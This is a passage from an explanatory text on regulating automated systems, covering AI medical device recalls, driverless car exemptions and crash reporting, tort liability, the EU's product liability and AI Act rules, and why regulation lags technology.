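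Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, and 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared through 510(k).

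The study is often useful to critics of fast clearance, but it does not show that missing validation leads to *early* recalls, because its statistical model predicted whether a device was ever recalled, not how soon. The study found separately that recalls cluster early. Many of the devices were new, so any recalls they had were bound to be early, but the clustering still appears when the study estimates how long devices last without a recall, using a method that accounts for this. About 3.4 percent had their first recall in the first year, compared with less than 1 percent a year in the fourth and fifth years.

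The link between recalls and missing validation is weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices and at first found a similar difference. Makers had recalled 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with a machine, and only 2.1 percent of software sold alone. A scanner can fail for reasons unrelated to AI, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for device type.

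Once Ren and colleagues adjusted for it and for other features, the gap shrank. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9 percent chance of a recall within a year without a study and 3.7 percent with one. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. They may also have adjusted for too much, because their model included problems that users reported after release. If poor testing causes those problems, adjusting for them hides part of its harm.

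Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm, because a recall may fix only a minor fault, and a dangerous device is not recalled if nobody notices the danger. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies accounted for 53 percent of the devices but 92 percent of the recalls. They suggest that investor pressure to launch faster may be one reason. Large companies may also have more customers who report faults.

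Lee and colleagues propose either requiring trials before clearance or granting clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. An expiring clearance seems better for software whose mistakes doctors can spot and correct, since patients benefit while the maker collects evidence. It would work poorly for something like Epic's sepsis model, whose misses looked like ordinary illness, unless the hospital compared the model's scores with what happened to patients.

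### Zoox and the Cybercab

American carmakers certify their own vehicles to federal standards that mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. None of these standards yet tests how well software drives, so Waymo could put cars with ordinary steering wheels and pedals on the road without federal approval of their driving. A car with no steering wheel faces more federal obstacles, because some standards were written for a human driver who needs mirrors and a brake pedal. NHTSA is rewriting those standards, but according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026), the existing ones remain in force until it finishes.

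Zoox, which Amazon owns, first tried to certify such a car itself. NHTSA investigated for more than two years and closed the investigation in 2025, when it gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the cars. Just Auto reports that Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that the cars met all the federal standards. The company could offer only free rides. An NHTSA letter about the demonstrations describes remote assistants who would monitor the cars, and says that Zoox would notify pedestrians through press releases, answers to common questions and community outreach. Few pedestrians read a company's press releases, so this was a weak form of the warning that Millar and Heppner wanted for bystanders.

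At the end of July 2026, NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards for two years, after finding that its car was at least as safe overall as one that met all eight. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The agency will issue authorisations that can expand as the technology matures, which makes this a form of staged release. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox must also report crashes and inappropriate stops, and that the agency can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems (Aletihad, 2026). Zoox planned to start charging for rides in Las Vegas on August 10.

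Tesla certified its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, and put it into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, without waiting for an exemption. NHTSA opened an investigation that day and announced it the next, according to the agency's file, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines how far Tesla relied on a judgment that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

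Tesla's argument has some logic, since a rule about where a driver's brake pedal must go makes little sense in a car with no driver. But if a company can decide for itself which rules apply, it can avoid the ones it finds inconvenient. Zoox spent years getting permission for a car with much the same legal problem. Self-certification also has a commercial advantage because it avoids the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year. If NHTSA lets Tesla's certification stand, future companies will have little reason to seek permission as Zoox did.

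Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects instead that being the only company with a commercial exemption gives Zoox an advantage over its rivals and might let it shape the rules they later have to meet. NHTSA's promise that oversight would evolve with Zoox's technology adds to this worry. Giving other companies exemptions on the same terms would remedy this and also weaken Tesla's excuse for going ahead without one.

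Neither procedure establishes whether the cars drive safely. Morrison said the equipment on the Zoox car exceeded the equivalent requirements, but NHTSA still wanted to make sure the driving software worked properly. The exemption lets the agency monitor the software closely as the fleet grows. Tesla faces no such conditions on its Cybercab unless NHTSA finds a violation or a defect. Tesla was already under investigation over other cars that had run red lights or crashed in poor visibility while using its self-driving software, according to ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026).

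### The proposed SELF DRIVE Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill in Congress, would prohibit the sale of an automated vehicle without a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle does not present an unreasonable risk. The safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions the system can handle, and the tests and criteria the company used. It would also have to explain how the vehicle detects pedestrians, obeys traffic law and responds to school buses.

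By September 30, 2027, NHTSA would have to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of the driving software. In principle, this would address the problem of using evidence from an old version to support the safety of a new one.

The most serious objection to the bill is that nobody would have to check the safety case. The company would give it to NHTSA only on request, and could sell the cars without waiting for a reply. *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would allow autonomous manufacturers to self-certify* quotes a letter to the House committee from Todd Spencer, who heads an association of independent truck drivers. Spencer wrote that the bill relied on the "unverified assertions of companies with a vested financial interest" and that the government might never see some safety cases.

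This objection is mostly right, but writing a safety case can expose gaps before release even if no regulator reads it. After a crash, NHTSA could request the document, and a victim's lawyers could try to obtain it. The bill says that compliance would not protect a company from ordinary liability. A company that had written down a danger and ignored it would have difficulty defending that decision to a jury, but this also gives the company a reason to keep doubts out of the safety case.

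The law firm Sidley points out in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* that federal vehicle standards must use objective terms, but the bill's test is whether a car responds "appropriately" and gives a driver "sufficient" time to take over. NHTSA and a company could easily disagree about whether a safety case meets that test.

In return for this rather weak duty, companies would get strong protection, since no state could ban the sale of an automated vehicle whose maker had developed the required safety case. States would keep their traffic laws, vehicle registration and inspections, and Sidley thinks they might still be able to revoke an existing operating licence. It would be fairer to protect companies only after NHTSA or an independent assessor had examined the safety case. That would delay some launches, but only briefly if the company had already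 written the safety case well.

Representative Bob Latta introduced the bill on February 5, 2026, and a subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 five days later. Congress did not pass versions from 2017 and 2021. In mid-June, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reported that the Energy and Commerce Committee had still not reached bipartisan agreement on the bill. Despite the title, the separate framework for trucks had passed only in another committee, by 62 votes to 2. The truck framework would require a safety case showing that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver, which is a clearer test than "unreasonable risk".

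### Reporting harm after release

Regulators who let cars onto the road without first checking how they drive need to learn about crashes quickly. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. When most of the crashes NHTSA later questioned took place, Tesla had to report a crash within one or five days of learning about it. NHTSA (2025) found that many of Tesla's reports arrived several months or more after the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

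The SELF DRIVE Act would replace this requirement for driverless cars and give companies much more time to report crashes. The deadline would be 30 days after a crash or 10 days after the company received notice of it, whichever was later. If a dangerous update caused crashes on its first day, the fleet could run for a month before NHTSA received a report. The bill would improve the data by making every company report its mileage for at least five years, so outsiders could calculate crash rates for companies besides Waymo. But illegal passes of school buses would not appear in the crash data unless the car hit something.

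A prompt report is also of little use if it leaves out the worst part of the incident. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

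Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next day, when they met state and federal officials. They tried to play a video that showed it, but a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings. They did not mention the dragging aloud, and Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise was legally required to report the dragging even if officials might have noticed it in the video.

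California, unlike the federal government, requires companies to get a permit before running driverless cars. On October 24, 2023, its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Within days, Cruise stopped running driverless cars nationwide. It later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to a state commission. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024 after putting more than $10 billion into the business.

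The fines total about $2.1 million, which a company of that size could treat as a minor expense. Losing the permits did far more damage, and it happened just three weeks after the crash because the state did not have to prove in court that the design was defective before stopping the cars. The main advantage of a permit is that a regulator can suspend it this way, which puts a large part of the business at risk each time the company decides whether to tell the truth.

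### How courts judge carelessness

The best-known American test of negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board and sank, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone there. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. If the precaution would reduce the risk without eliminating it, P is the reduction in probability. In the testing example, the second month costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $20 million accident by 9 percentage points. P × L is $1.8 million, which is more than the month costs, so skipping it would be careless. The third month lowers the chance by only 4 points. That reduction is worth $800,000, which is less than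 the month costs, so the company may release the system without it.

The formula can give uncomfortable answers, and might have allowed Uber to remove the second crew members from its test cars. If a second crew member costs $30 an hour and the car averages 20 miles an hour, the extra person adds $1.5 million to the cost of a million miles of testing. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the formula requires the extra person only if this would prevent more than 0.15 deaths per million miles, which is about 14 times the American road death rate in 2013. On the same assumptions, having supervisors watch 1 percent of the recordings of Uber's drivers would have cost about $15,000 per million miles, and the formula would have required it if it prevented more than one death in 670 million miles.

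Courts rarely do this calculation. They mostly ask jurors what a reasonable person or company would have done, and jurors may consider industry custom.

B should also include any harm that waiting does. If a second month of testing would also lead to $1 million in harm from crashes by human drivers, that month's total burden is $2 million. That exceeds the $1.8 million benefit, so the company should release the system after one month. But the people those drivers injure can't sue the company for delaying its safer car. Liability can therefore make companies too cautious about releasing good systems, just as politicians are when only the victims of early release can testify.

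Negligence law can also lead companies to run too many machines. Shavell shows that a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it ignores them when deciding how many machines to run. Strict liability corrects this by making the company pay whether or not anyone was careless. The problem is worse for a sidewalk robot making deliveries that nobody would otherwise have made than for a safe robotaxi, which reduces total harm each time it replaces a human driver.

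### The Benavides verdict

People hurt by a product can also argue that its design was defective. Many American courts ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design, a test much like the Hand formula. Some, including Florida's, also ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

In April 2019, a Tesla driver in Key Largo, Florida, dropped a phone and reached for it while using Autopilot, a feature that steers and controls speed while a person supervises. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Their lawyers argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that its marketing led drivers to trust the feature too much. Tesla replied that the driver had been pressing the accelerator,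 which overrode the automatic speed control, and had admitted fault.

A federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible in August 2025. It put the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned Tesla a third of the blame, making its share about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. The trial judge let the verdict stand, and Tesla appealed.

Tesla's best argument is that this was an ordinary case of a distracted driver, whose foot was on the accelerator, but the jury did not have to choose a single cause. The maker of a system that needs constant supervision can expect some drivers to stop paying attention, as Google found with its own employees in 2013. Restricting the feature to suitable roads would have been a fairly small burden, at least if it did not remove a safety benefit elsewhere.

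The case took more than six years to reach a verdict. In that time, Tesla sold millions of cars and changed its software repeatedly. Liability can still influence a company before a verdict, because its lawyers and insurers try to predict how courts will rule. A start-up with a year's money left has less reason to worry about a judgment that may come after it has been sold or closed.

### Europe's new liability rules

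The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts assess whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect.

The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption could cover a hobbyist who publishes a model, but not a carmaker that puts the same model into a vehicle.

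A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. Under the new directive, it can't use that defence if the defect came from a software update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If a company sells a safe car in 2027 and sends out a faulty update in 2028, it is liable for injuries the update causes. If Waymo's school-bus update had led to a child's injury under these rules, Waymo could not have used the earlier software's good record as a defence.

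A company also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company knew, so a developer can't qualify just by doing little testing. For software, the relevant period continues while the manufacturer controls the product. A fault that was impossible to find at launch may become discoverable after a few thousand cars have used the software, and the company then has to deal with it, which gives the company a reason to monitor the software carefully after release. Member states may limit or remove the defence, so a company could win in one country and lose over the same defect in another.

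The directive also makes it easier to sue a company that holds all the evidence. A court can order the company to disclose relevant material once the victim has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court may also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the claim is likely correct. These rules address Shavell's concern about companies that escape lawsuits, and should help someone injured by a car or a medical device.

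The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as a false debt or a wrongly refused payment. Its rules would therefore not have helped most victims of Robodebt. Someone who became ill from the stress might have a claim, but anyone who only lost money would need to rely on other law.

### Does liability slow releases or make them safer?

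A demanding approval process could slow a release or speed it up. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that court mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages companies from starting useful activities. They suggest that if a regulator sets safety standards in advance, complying with them should reduce a company's liability and sometimes remove it. On this view, demanding approval can speed up a good release by making its legal consequences clearer.

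American law already bases medical device makers' liability partly on how rigorously the FDA reviewed the device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the design of devices that had passed the FDA's most rigorous review. Makers can generally still face such claims over devices cleared through 510(k), which compares a new device with an older one. This makes sense because such a comparison is weak evidence of safety. The same reasoning supports keeping liability in place, as the SELF DRIVE Act does, because a safety case that nobody has checked is even weaker evidence.

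The available data come mostly from older industries. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers and found that those with moderately higher liability costs spent more on research, probably because safer designs became more valuable. Very high costs had the opposite effect. The study measured research spending rather than release dates or injuries, and companies in risky industries differ in ways other than their liability costs.

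Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a clearer case of liability harming innovation in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). A company that made jaw implants went bankrupt after the implants failed, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for them. DuPont won most of these cases, but it and other suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants because they earned little from each implant and could face enormous legal costs. Patents for new implants fell sharply. Something similar could happen if courts held the supplier of a cheap, general-purpose AI model liable for every medical product built on it.

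No comparable study has isolated the effect of liability on the release dates or injury rates of driverless cars or AI models. Uber removed its second crew members despite the prospect of lawsuits, and Tesla launched the Cybercab 13 months after the Benavides verdict. But two cases can't show how companies usually respond to liability.

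## Why do rules fall behind the technology, and can they keep up?

Liability can apply to a new machine as soon as it hurts somebody. Rules that apply before release take longer, because someone first has to work out what to require. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, and the United States still has no federal test of how well a car's software drives.

This is an example of the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and regulators that govern it. Carp (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, credits the phrase to a 2011 essay by the legal scholar Gary Marchant. David Collingridge had described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. Once the harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology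 that changing it is slow and expensive.

Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because lawmakers who act sooner know less. Ten years ago, a regulator writing rules for driverless cars would have thought of pedestrians and red lights, but probably not of a car that illegally passes a school bus to get out of the bus's way.

### Why lawmaking is slow

Some of the delay is deliberate. Carp points out that the American constitution requires both houses of Congress and the president to consider a bill, to keep laws from changing too hastily. Legislators also have more problems than they have time to address. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that they usually act only in brief "policy windows", when an issue is urgent, a solution is ready and the politics allow it. If they miss a window, the next may be years away.

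Regulators can move faster, but only within the powers a legislature has given them, and the legislature may not have anticipated the technology. Companies also lobby regulators, some to keep out a rival's invention and others to avoid safety rules for their own. Procedure adds further delay, and a typical federal rule takes one to two years from formal proposal to publication, according to research Carp cites. A company that updates its software every month would release 12 to 24 versions in that time.

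Lawyers call the build-up of procedure "ossification". In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) describes officials who have to prepare for lawsuits as well as public comments, so they write rules "for imagined litigation". Some agencies avoid making rules and issue informal guidance instead.

### When does a lag cause harm?

A lag can lead to releasing too early or releasing too late, depending on what the law allows in the meantime.

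| Situation | Example | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| No rule exists | How driverless cars must behave on American roads | Companies decide for themselves, so an unsafe system may come out too early |
| A rule exists but was written for older technology | American standards for headlights and brake pedals | The rule may block a safe system, which then comes out too late |
| A rule exists but does not apply yet | The EU's duties for high-risk AI | Companies may release systems without meeting the duties |

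### The headlights Americans couldn't have

Adaptive headlights, a small automated system, show how long an old rule can hold back a new product. Ordinary headlights make a driver choose between low beams, which may not reach far enough, and high beams, which dazzle other people. Adaptive headlights use a camera and software to dim only the part of the beam that would reach another driver's eyes.

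The American lighting standard drew on engineering standards from the 1960s, which assumed separate high and low beams, according to Reason Foundation's *Keeping Auto Safety Regulations Current In a Rapidly Evolving Technology Landscape*. Carmakers were unsure whether the lighting standard allowed adaptive headlights, and NHTSA had not formally answered the question. Most of the dates below come from the rule that eventually permitted adaptive headlights, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2022).

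| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | European rules first allow adaptive headlights |
| March 2013 | Toyota asks NHTSA to change the American standard |
| June 2016 | SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes a test for them |
| October 2018 | NHTSA proposes a rule |
| November 2021 | Congress orders NHTSA to finish the rule within two years |
| February 2022 | NHTSA issues the rule, effective the same day |

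Toyota waited almost nine years for the final rule, including more than five years before NHTSA proposed a rule. Studies that measure the delay from the proposal would miss most of it.

Europe moved faster partly because it uses premarket approval for cars. An engineer from an approved testing body drives the car on various roads and judges whether the headlights dazzle anyone. American carmakers certify their own cars against objective standards, so NHTSA needed a track test with numerical limits on glare. SAE's version of the test allows no more than 0.3 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, to reach an oncoming driver 120 metres away. Premarket approval let Europeans have this safety feature 16 years earlier, although people usually associate such approval with delay. An examiner can judge a product before anyone has devised a precise test for it, but two examiners may disagree.

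Carmakers then needed more time to meet the American test. Rivian's head of lighting, who had earlier worked on the technology at Jaguar Land Rover, said in TechSpot's *US drivers are finally getting the adaptive headlights Europe has had* (2026) that a measurable standard has advantages but is much harder to engineer for. By September 2026, Tesla had turned on adaptive headlights in four models and Rivian was making them available across its range, while Audi, Volvo and Mercedes-Benz planned them for 2027 models. Some cars already sold in the US had suitable lamps, but their makers used the lamps mainly for light shows when the driver arrived or left.

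NHTSA said it could not practicably estimate the rule's benefits, but a rough calculation is possible. The agency quotes a finding that 29 percent of road deaths in 2014 happened in the dark on unlit roads, which would be about 11,600 of 40,000 deaths a year. If we guess that one car in 20 would have had adaptive headlights, and that they would have prevented one in 20 of such deaths involving those cars, the delay led to about 29 more deaths a year.

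NHTSA had good reason to be careful. Glare can make it harder for other drivers to see, and more than 5,000 people had commented when the agency asked about it in 2001. NHTSA also found that SAE's test was inadequate because it had no actual curves. But these concerns do not explain why NHTSA took until February 2022 to refuse Volkswagen's 2016 request to sell a limited number of cars with the headlights. A limited exemption would have been a staged release, and could have provided evidence about glare while NHTSA worked on the rule.

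The new rule also became outdated quickly. Nearly three years after it came out, NHTSA (2024) turned down petitions to reconsider it. In October 2026, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that current standards still kept carmakers from using the latest safety lighting. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Moves to Modernize Outdated Vehicle Lighting Standards*, up to 18 people from industry, safety groups and research will help negotiate new standards.

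### Cars without brake pedals

American brake standards are also written as if every car had a human driver. In *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019), NHTSA asked the public how to test cars without manual controls against standards like these. The agency proposed a change to the brake standard seven years later, on June 26, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

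NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* explains that a car designed never to have a human driver would no longer need a hand or foot brake, but would still have to stop within the same distance. This is sensible because the pedal was only a means of stopping the car. The agency has proposed similar changes to its standards on gear shifting, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and tyre labels.

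NHTSA is also proposing new equipment for automated vehicles. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, suggests that an October proposal favours Tesla. The worry about lobbying is fair, but Tesla would not be the only company to benefit, because Zoox's car also has no steering wheel.

None of these changes tests how the software drives. NHTSA is planning separate rules for that, after problems such as Waymo's cars passing school buses, driving into construction zones at speed and getting in the way of emergency crews. Morrison wants them finished before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget lists the first step, a request for public comment, for October 2026. That leaves about 27 months before the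 term ends for comments, a proposal and a final rule. The headlight rule took 40 months from proposal to final rule, and deciding how a car should behave in traffic is much harder than measuring glare.

Driving tests could keep incompetent systems off the road, but a car that passes a school-bus test 20 times out of 20 might still fail about one time in seven, so NHTSA would still need crash data and staged release.

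The order of these changes also matters. NHTSA can now attach safety conditions to exemptions like the one it gave Zoox, but it expects that such exemptions may become unnecessary once it updates its equipment standards. If it finishes those updates before the driving rules, it will lose this power over the cars and be left only with investigations after something goes wrong. On the day it proposed the brake change, it also withdrew a proposed safety and transparency programme for automated vehicles. NHTSA could avoid a gap in oversight by keeping either the old equipment rules or reporting conditions in place until the driving rules take effect.

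### Europe's postponed AI rules

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. Lawmakers had to add duties for general-purpose models while negotiating the law, which they passed in 2024. The law's high-risk category covers AI used in areas such as hiring, credit, education and public benefits. Companies that sell such systems must assess their risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and reach an "appropriate level of accuracy".

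These duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. A stand-alone hiring program will come under the rules more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

The main stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies had missed their April 2025 deadline. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to have met the matching duty in the Act. Without a standard, a company and a regulator may disagree about what level of accuracy is appropriate, and small companies can't easily afford lawyers to argue the point.

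Critics answer that the standards are optional. The duties are in the Act itself, and a company doesn't need a standard to keep records or let a person overrule its software. Delay also gives companies more time to sell systems that may never have to comply, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

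The missing standards justify delaying the accuracy duty more than they justify delaying the other duties. Lawmakers could have started the record-keeping and human oversight duties on time and postponed only those that need technical measurements. The Commission's plan would have started the duties when the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Companies help write those standards, so some of them would have gained by working slowly. Lawmakers improved this part of the plan by fixing the dates, which removes that incentive unless companies expect another postponement.

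The Act might not have stopped Robodebt even if it had applied in Australia. Under its recitals, the definition of AI should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and Robodebt used simple arithmetic to spread a year's income over 26 fortnights. A law aimed at a particular technology can miss the same harm when older software causes it.

### The case for leaving the law alone

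Dickinson thinks this kind of law is usually a mistake, and that lawmakers do more damage by acting early than by waiting. Negligence, fraud and contract law don't depend on the technology involved, so they apply to new machines immediately, and judges can work out the details as cases arrive.

Courts and tribunals have handled some recent cases under existing law, without needing a new law on AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation and made the airline pay about C$800 to a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court let a job applicant sue under existing discrimination law a company whose software screened applicants for employers.

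Early rules can also go wrong in ways that are difficult to fix. The main example in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) is a set of bills in California and New York that would apply strict duties to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The sponsors meant to cover only the largest models, but computing power grows quickly and is an imperfect measure of danger. If a threshold is 100 times what an ordinary model uses today, and that use grows fourfold each year, ordinary models will cross it in about 3.3 years. The paper also cites a California rule on furniture flammability that became a nationwide standard and filled homes with potentially toxic flame retardants.

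Dickinson's longest example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hackers. It banned "exceeding authorized access" to certain computers, and a 1996 amendment extended it to almost any machine connected to the internet. Once such machines were common, employers and prosecutors could argue that someone who broke an office computer policy had committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court rejected this reading in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for personal reasons.

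This example partly undermines Dickinson's argument. The law caused trouble because its wording was broad, and Dickinson normally prefers broad principles to narrow rules. The courts that were supposed to adapt the law also disagreed for years before the Supreme Court settled the matter. The headlight standard is better evidence for Dickinson, since it described a particular design and then kept out a better one.

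General law also depends on someone noticing a harm, proving it and suing, which takes time. Robodebt was unlawful from the start under existing Australian law, yet it ran for four years. Dickinson and Frazier reply that slow courts are better than mistakes written into a statute, and that lawsuits reveal facts no legislator could have predicted. Their argument is persuasive for ordinary car crashes, but much less so for hidden harms like Robodebt's or for a disaster whose damages nobody could pay.

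### Can a general law stop AI development?

A lawsuit filed on November 12, 2026, tests whether rules can keep up with the technology. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity and rely on California's law against unfair business practices.

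That law is very general. It bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and judges can order a company to stop. The suit shows that people can take a new danger to court without waiting for a new statute. In some consumer cases, California courts decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its usefulness against its harm, which resembles the comparison of H and B at the start of this subject. A judge who applied that test here would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened and compare it with benefits to medicine and science that are also uncertain.

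The plaintiffs face a more immediate obstacle. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show they lost money or property because of the practice. That is easy for someone who bought a falsely advertised product but hard for someone who fears a future disaster.

Either outcome would be a problem for the view that general law is enough. If the case fails because nobody has yet suffered the kind of loss the law requires, then the law can't prevent a harm that would be too large to compensate afterwards. If it succeeds, one judge will have stopped a major line of research based on predictions, which is the kind of sweeping early decision Dickinson does not trust legislators to make. A legislature could at least hear from many experts, set up a specialist regulator and impose something less drastic than a halt.

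### Rules that set a goal

One way to write a rule that lasts is to state the result a company must achieve and let it choose the method. The proposed brake standard, for example, would keep the stopping distance requirement but no longer require a pedal. If the headlight standard had always limited glare instead of describing two beams, it might have allowed adaptive headlights without a new rule.

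The difficulty with performance goals is checking whether they have been met. New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with performance goals in the early 1990s. Builders then used new designs and wall coverings that inspectors were not equipped to judge, and tens of thousands of homes let in water and rotted. Builders' use of untreated timber, which rots faster, also contributed. A 2009 report by PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the cost at about NZ$11 billion. A leaking house can look sound for years before anyone finds the damage, and an automated benefits program can also make mistakes that go unnoticed for years.

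Goal-based rules work best where a test can quickly and clearly show whether a system meets the goal, as with brakes. Without such a test, the regulator needs staff who can judge a company's evidence, which costs money and provides less certainty than a fixed rule.

### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product on a limited number of people for a limited time while a regulator supervises. The regulator may relax some rules or explain how they apply. The sandbox addresses Collingridge's dilemma because the regulator learns about harms while the product is still easy to change.

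Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli et al., 2020) found that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering it than comparable companies that had not entered. This suggests that sandboxes help new companies reach the market, but the amount of capital raised doesn't show whether their customers were better protected. Investors may also have treated admission as a mark of approval.

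The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Companies in a sandbox that follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaking the Act, but they remain liable for any harm they do to others. This is a good compromise because it encourages companies to show a regulator their problems while still letting injured bystanders claim compensation.

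### Expiry dates and deadlines for updating

If lawmakers insist on regulating AI, Dickinson and Frazier want each law to expire unless lawmakers renew it. They would also delay each law until a regulator has the skills to enforce it, and require a later review of whether it reduced the harm it targeted. They argue for these ideas but give no results from laws that have used them.

Lawmakers have some experience with expiry dates. The 1992 law that made the FDA review drugs faster in exchange for fees expires every five years, which has forced Congress to renegotiate it each time. Congress has always renewed it, and in 2007 it used the renewal to put more of the fee money into monitoring drugs after release. The deadline works partly because the FDA would lose much of its funding if Congress did nothing, so all sides want a deal.

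Expiry dates do not always lead to a careful review. Congress set expiry dates for 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A good rule can also expire just because legislators are busy or divided. It is safer to require a review of a safety rule by a fixed date and keep the rule in force until somebody changes it.

The Reason Foundation proposes a deadline of this kind. When its piece appeared, half of the 257 outside technical standards in NHTSA's rules dated from before 1980. For all-terrain vehicles, another American agency has 120 days after the standards body revises its standard to start updating the rule or explain why it won't. Under the same duty, NHTSA would have had to respond to the headlight test SAE published in June 2016 by about October 2016, two years before it did. The duty would not have sped up the remaining work, but it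 adds little work and makes requests harder to ignore.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

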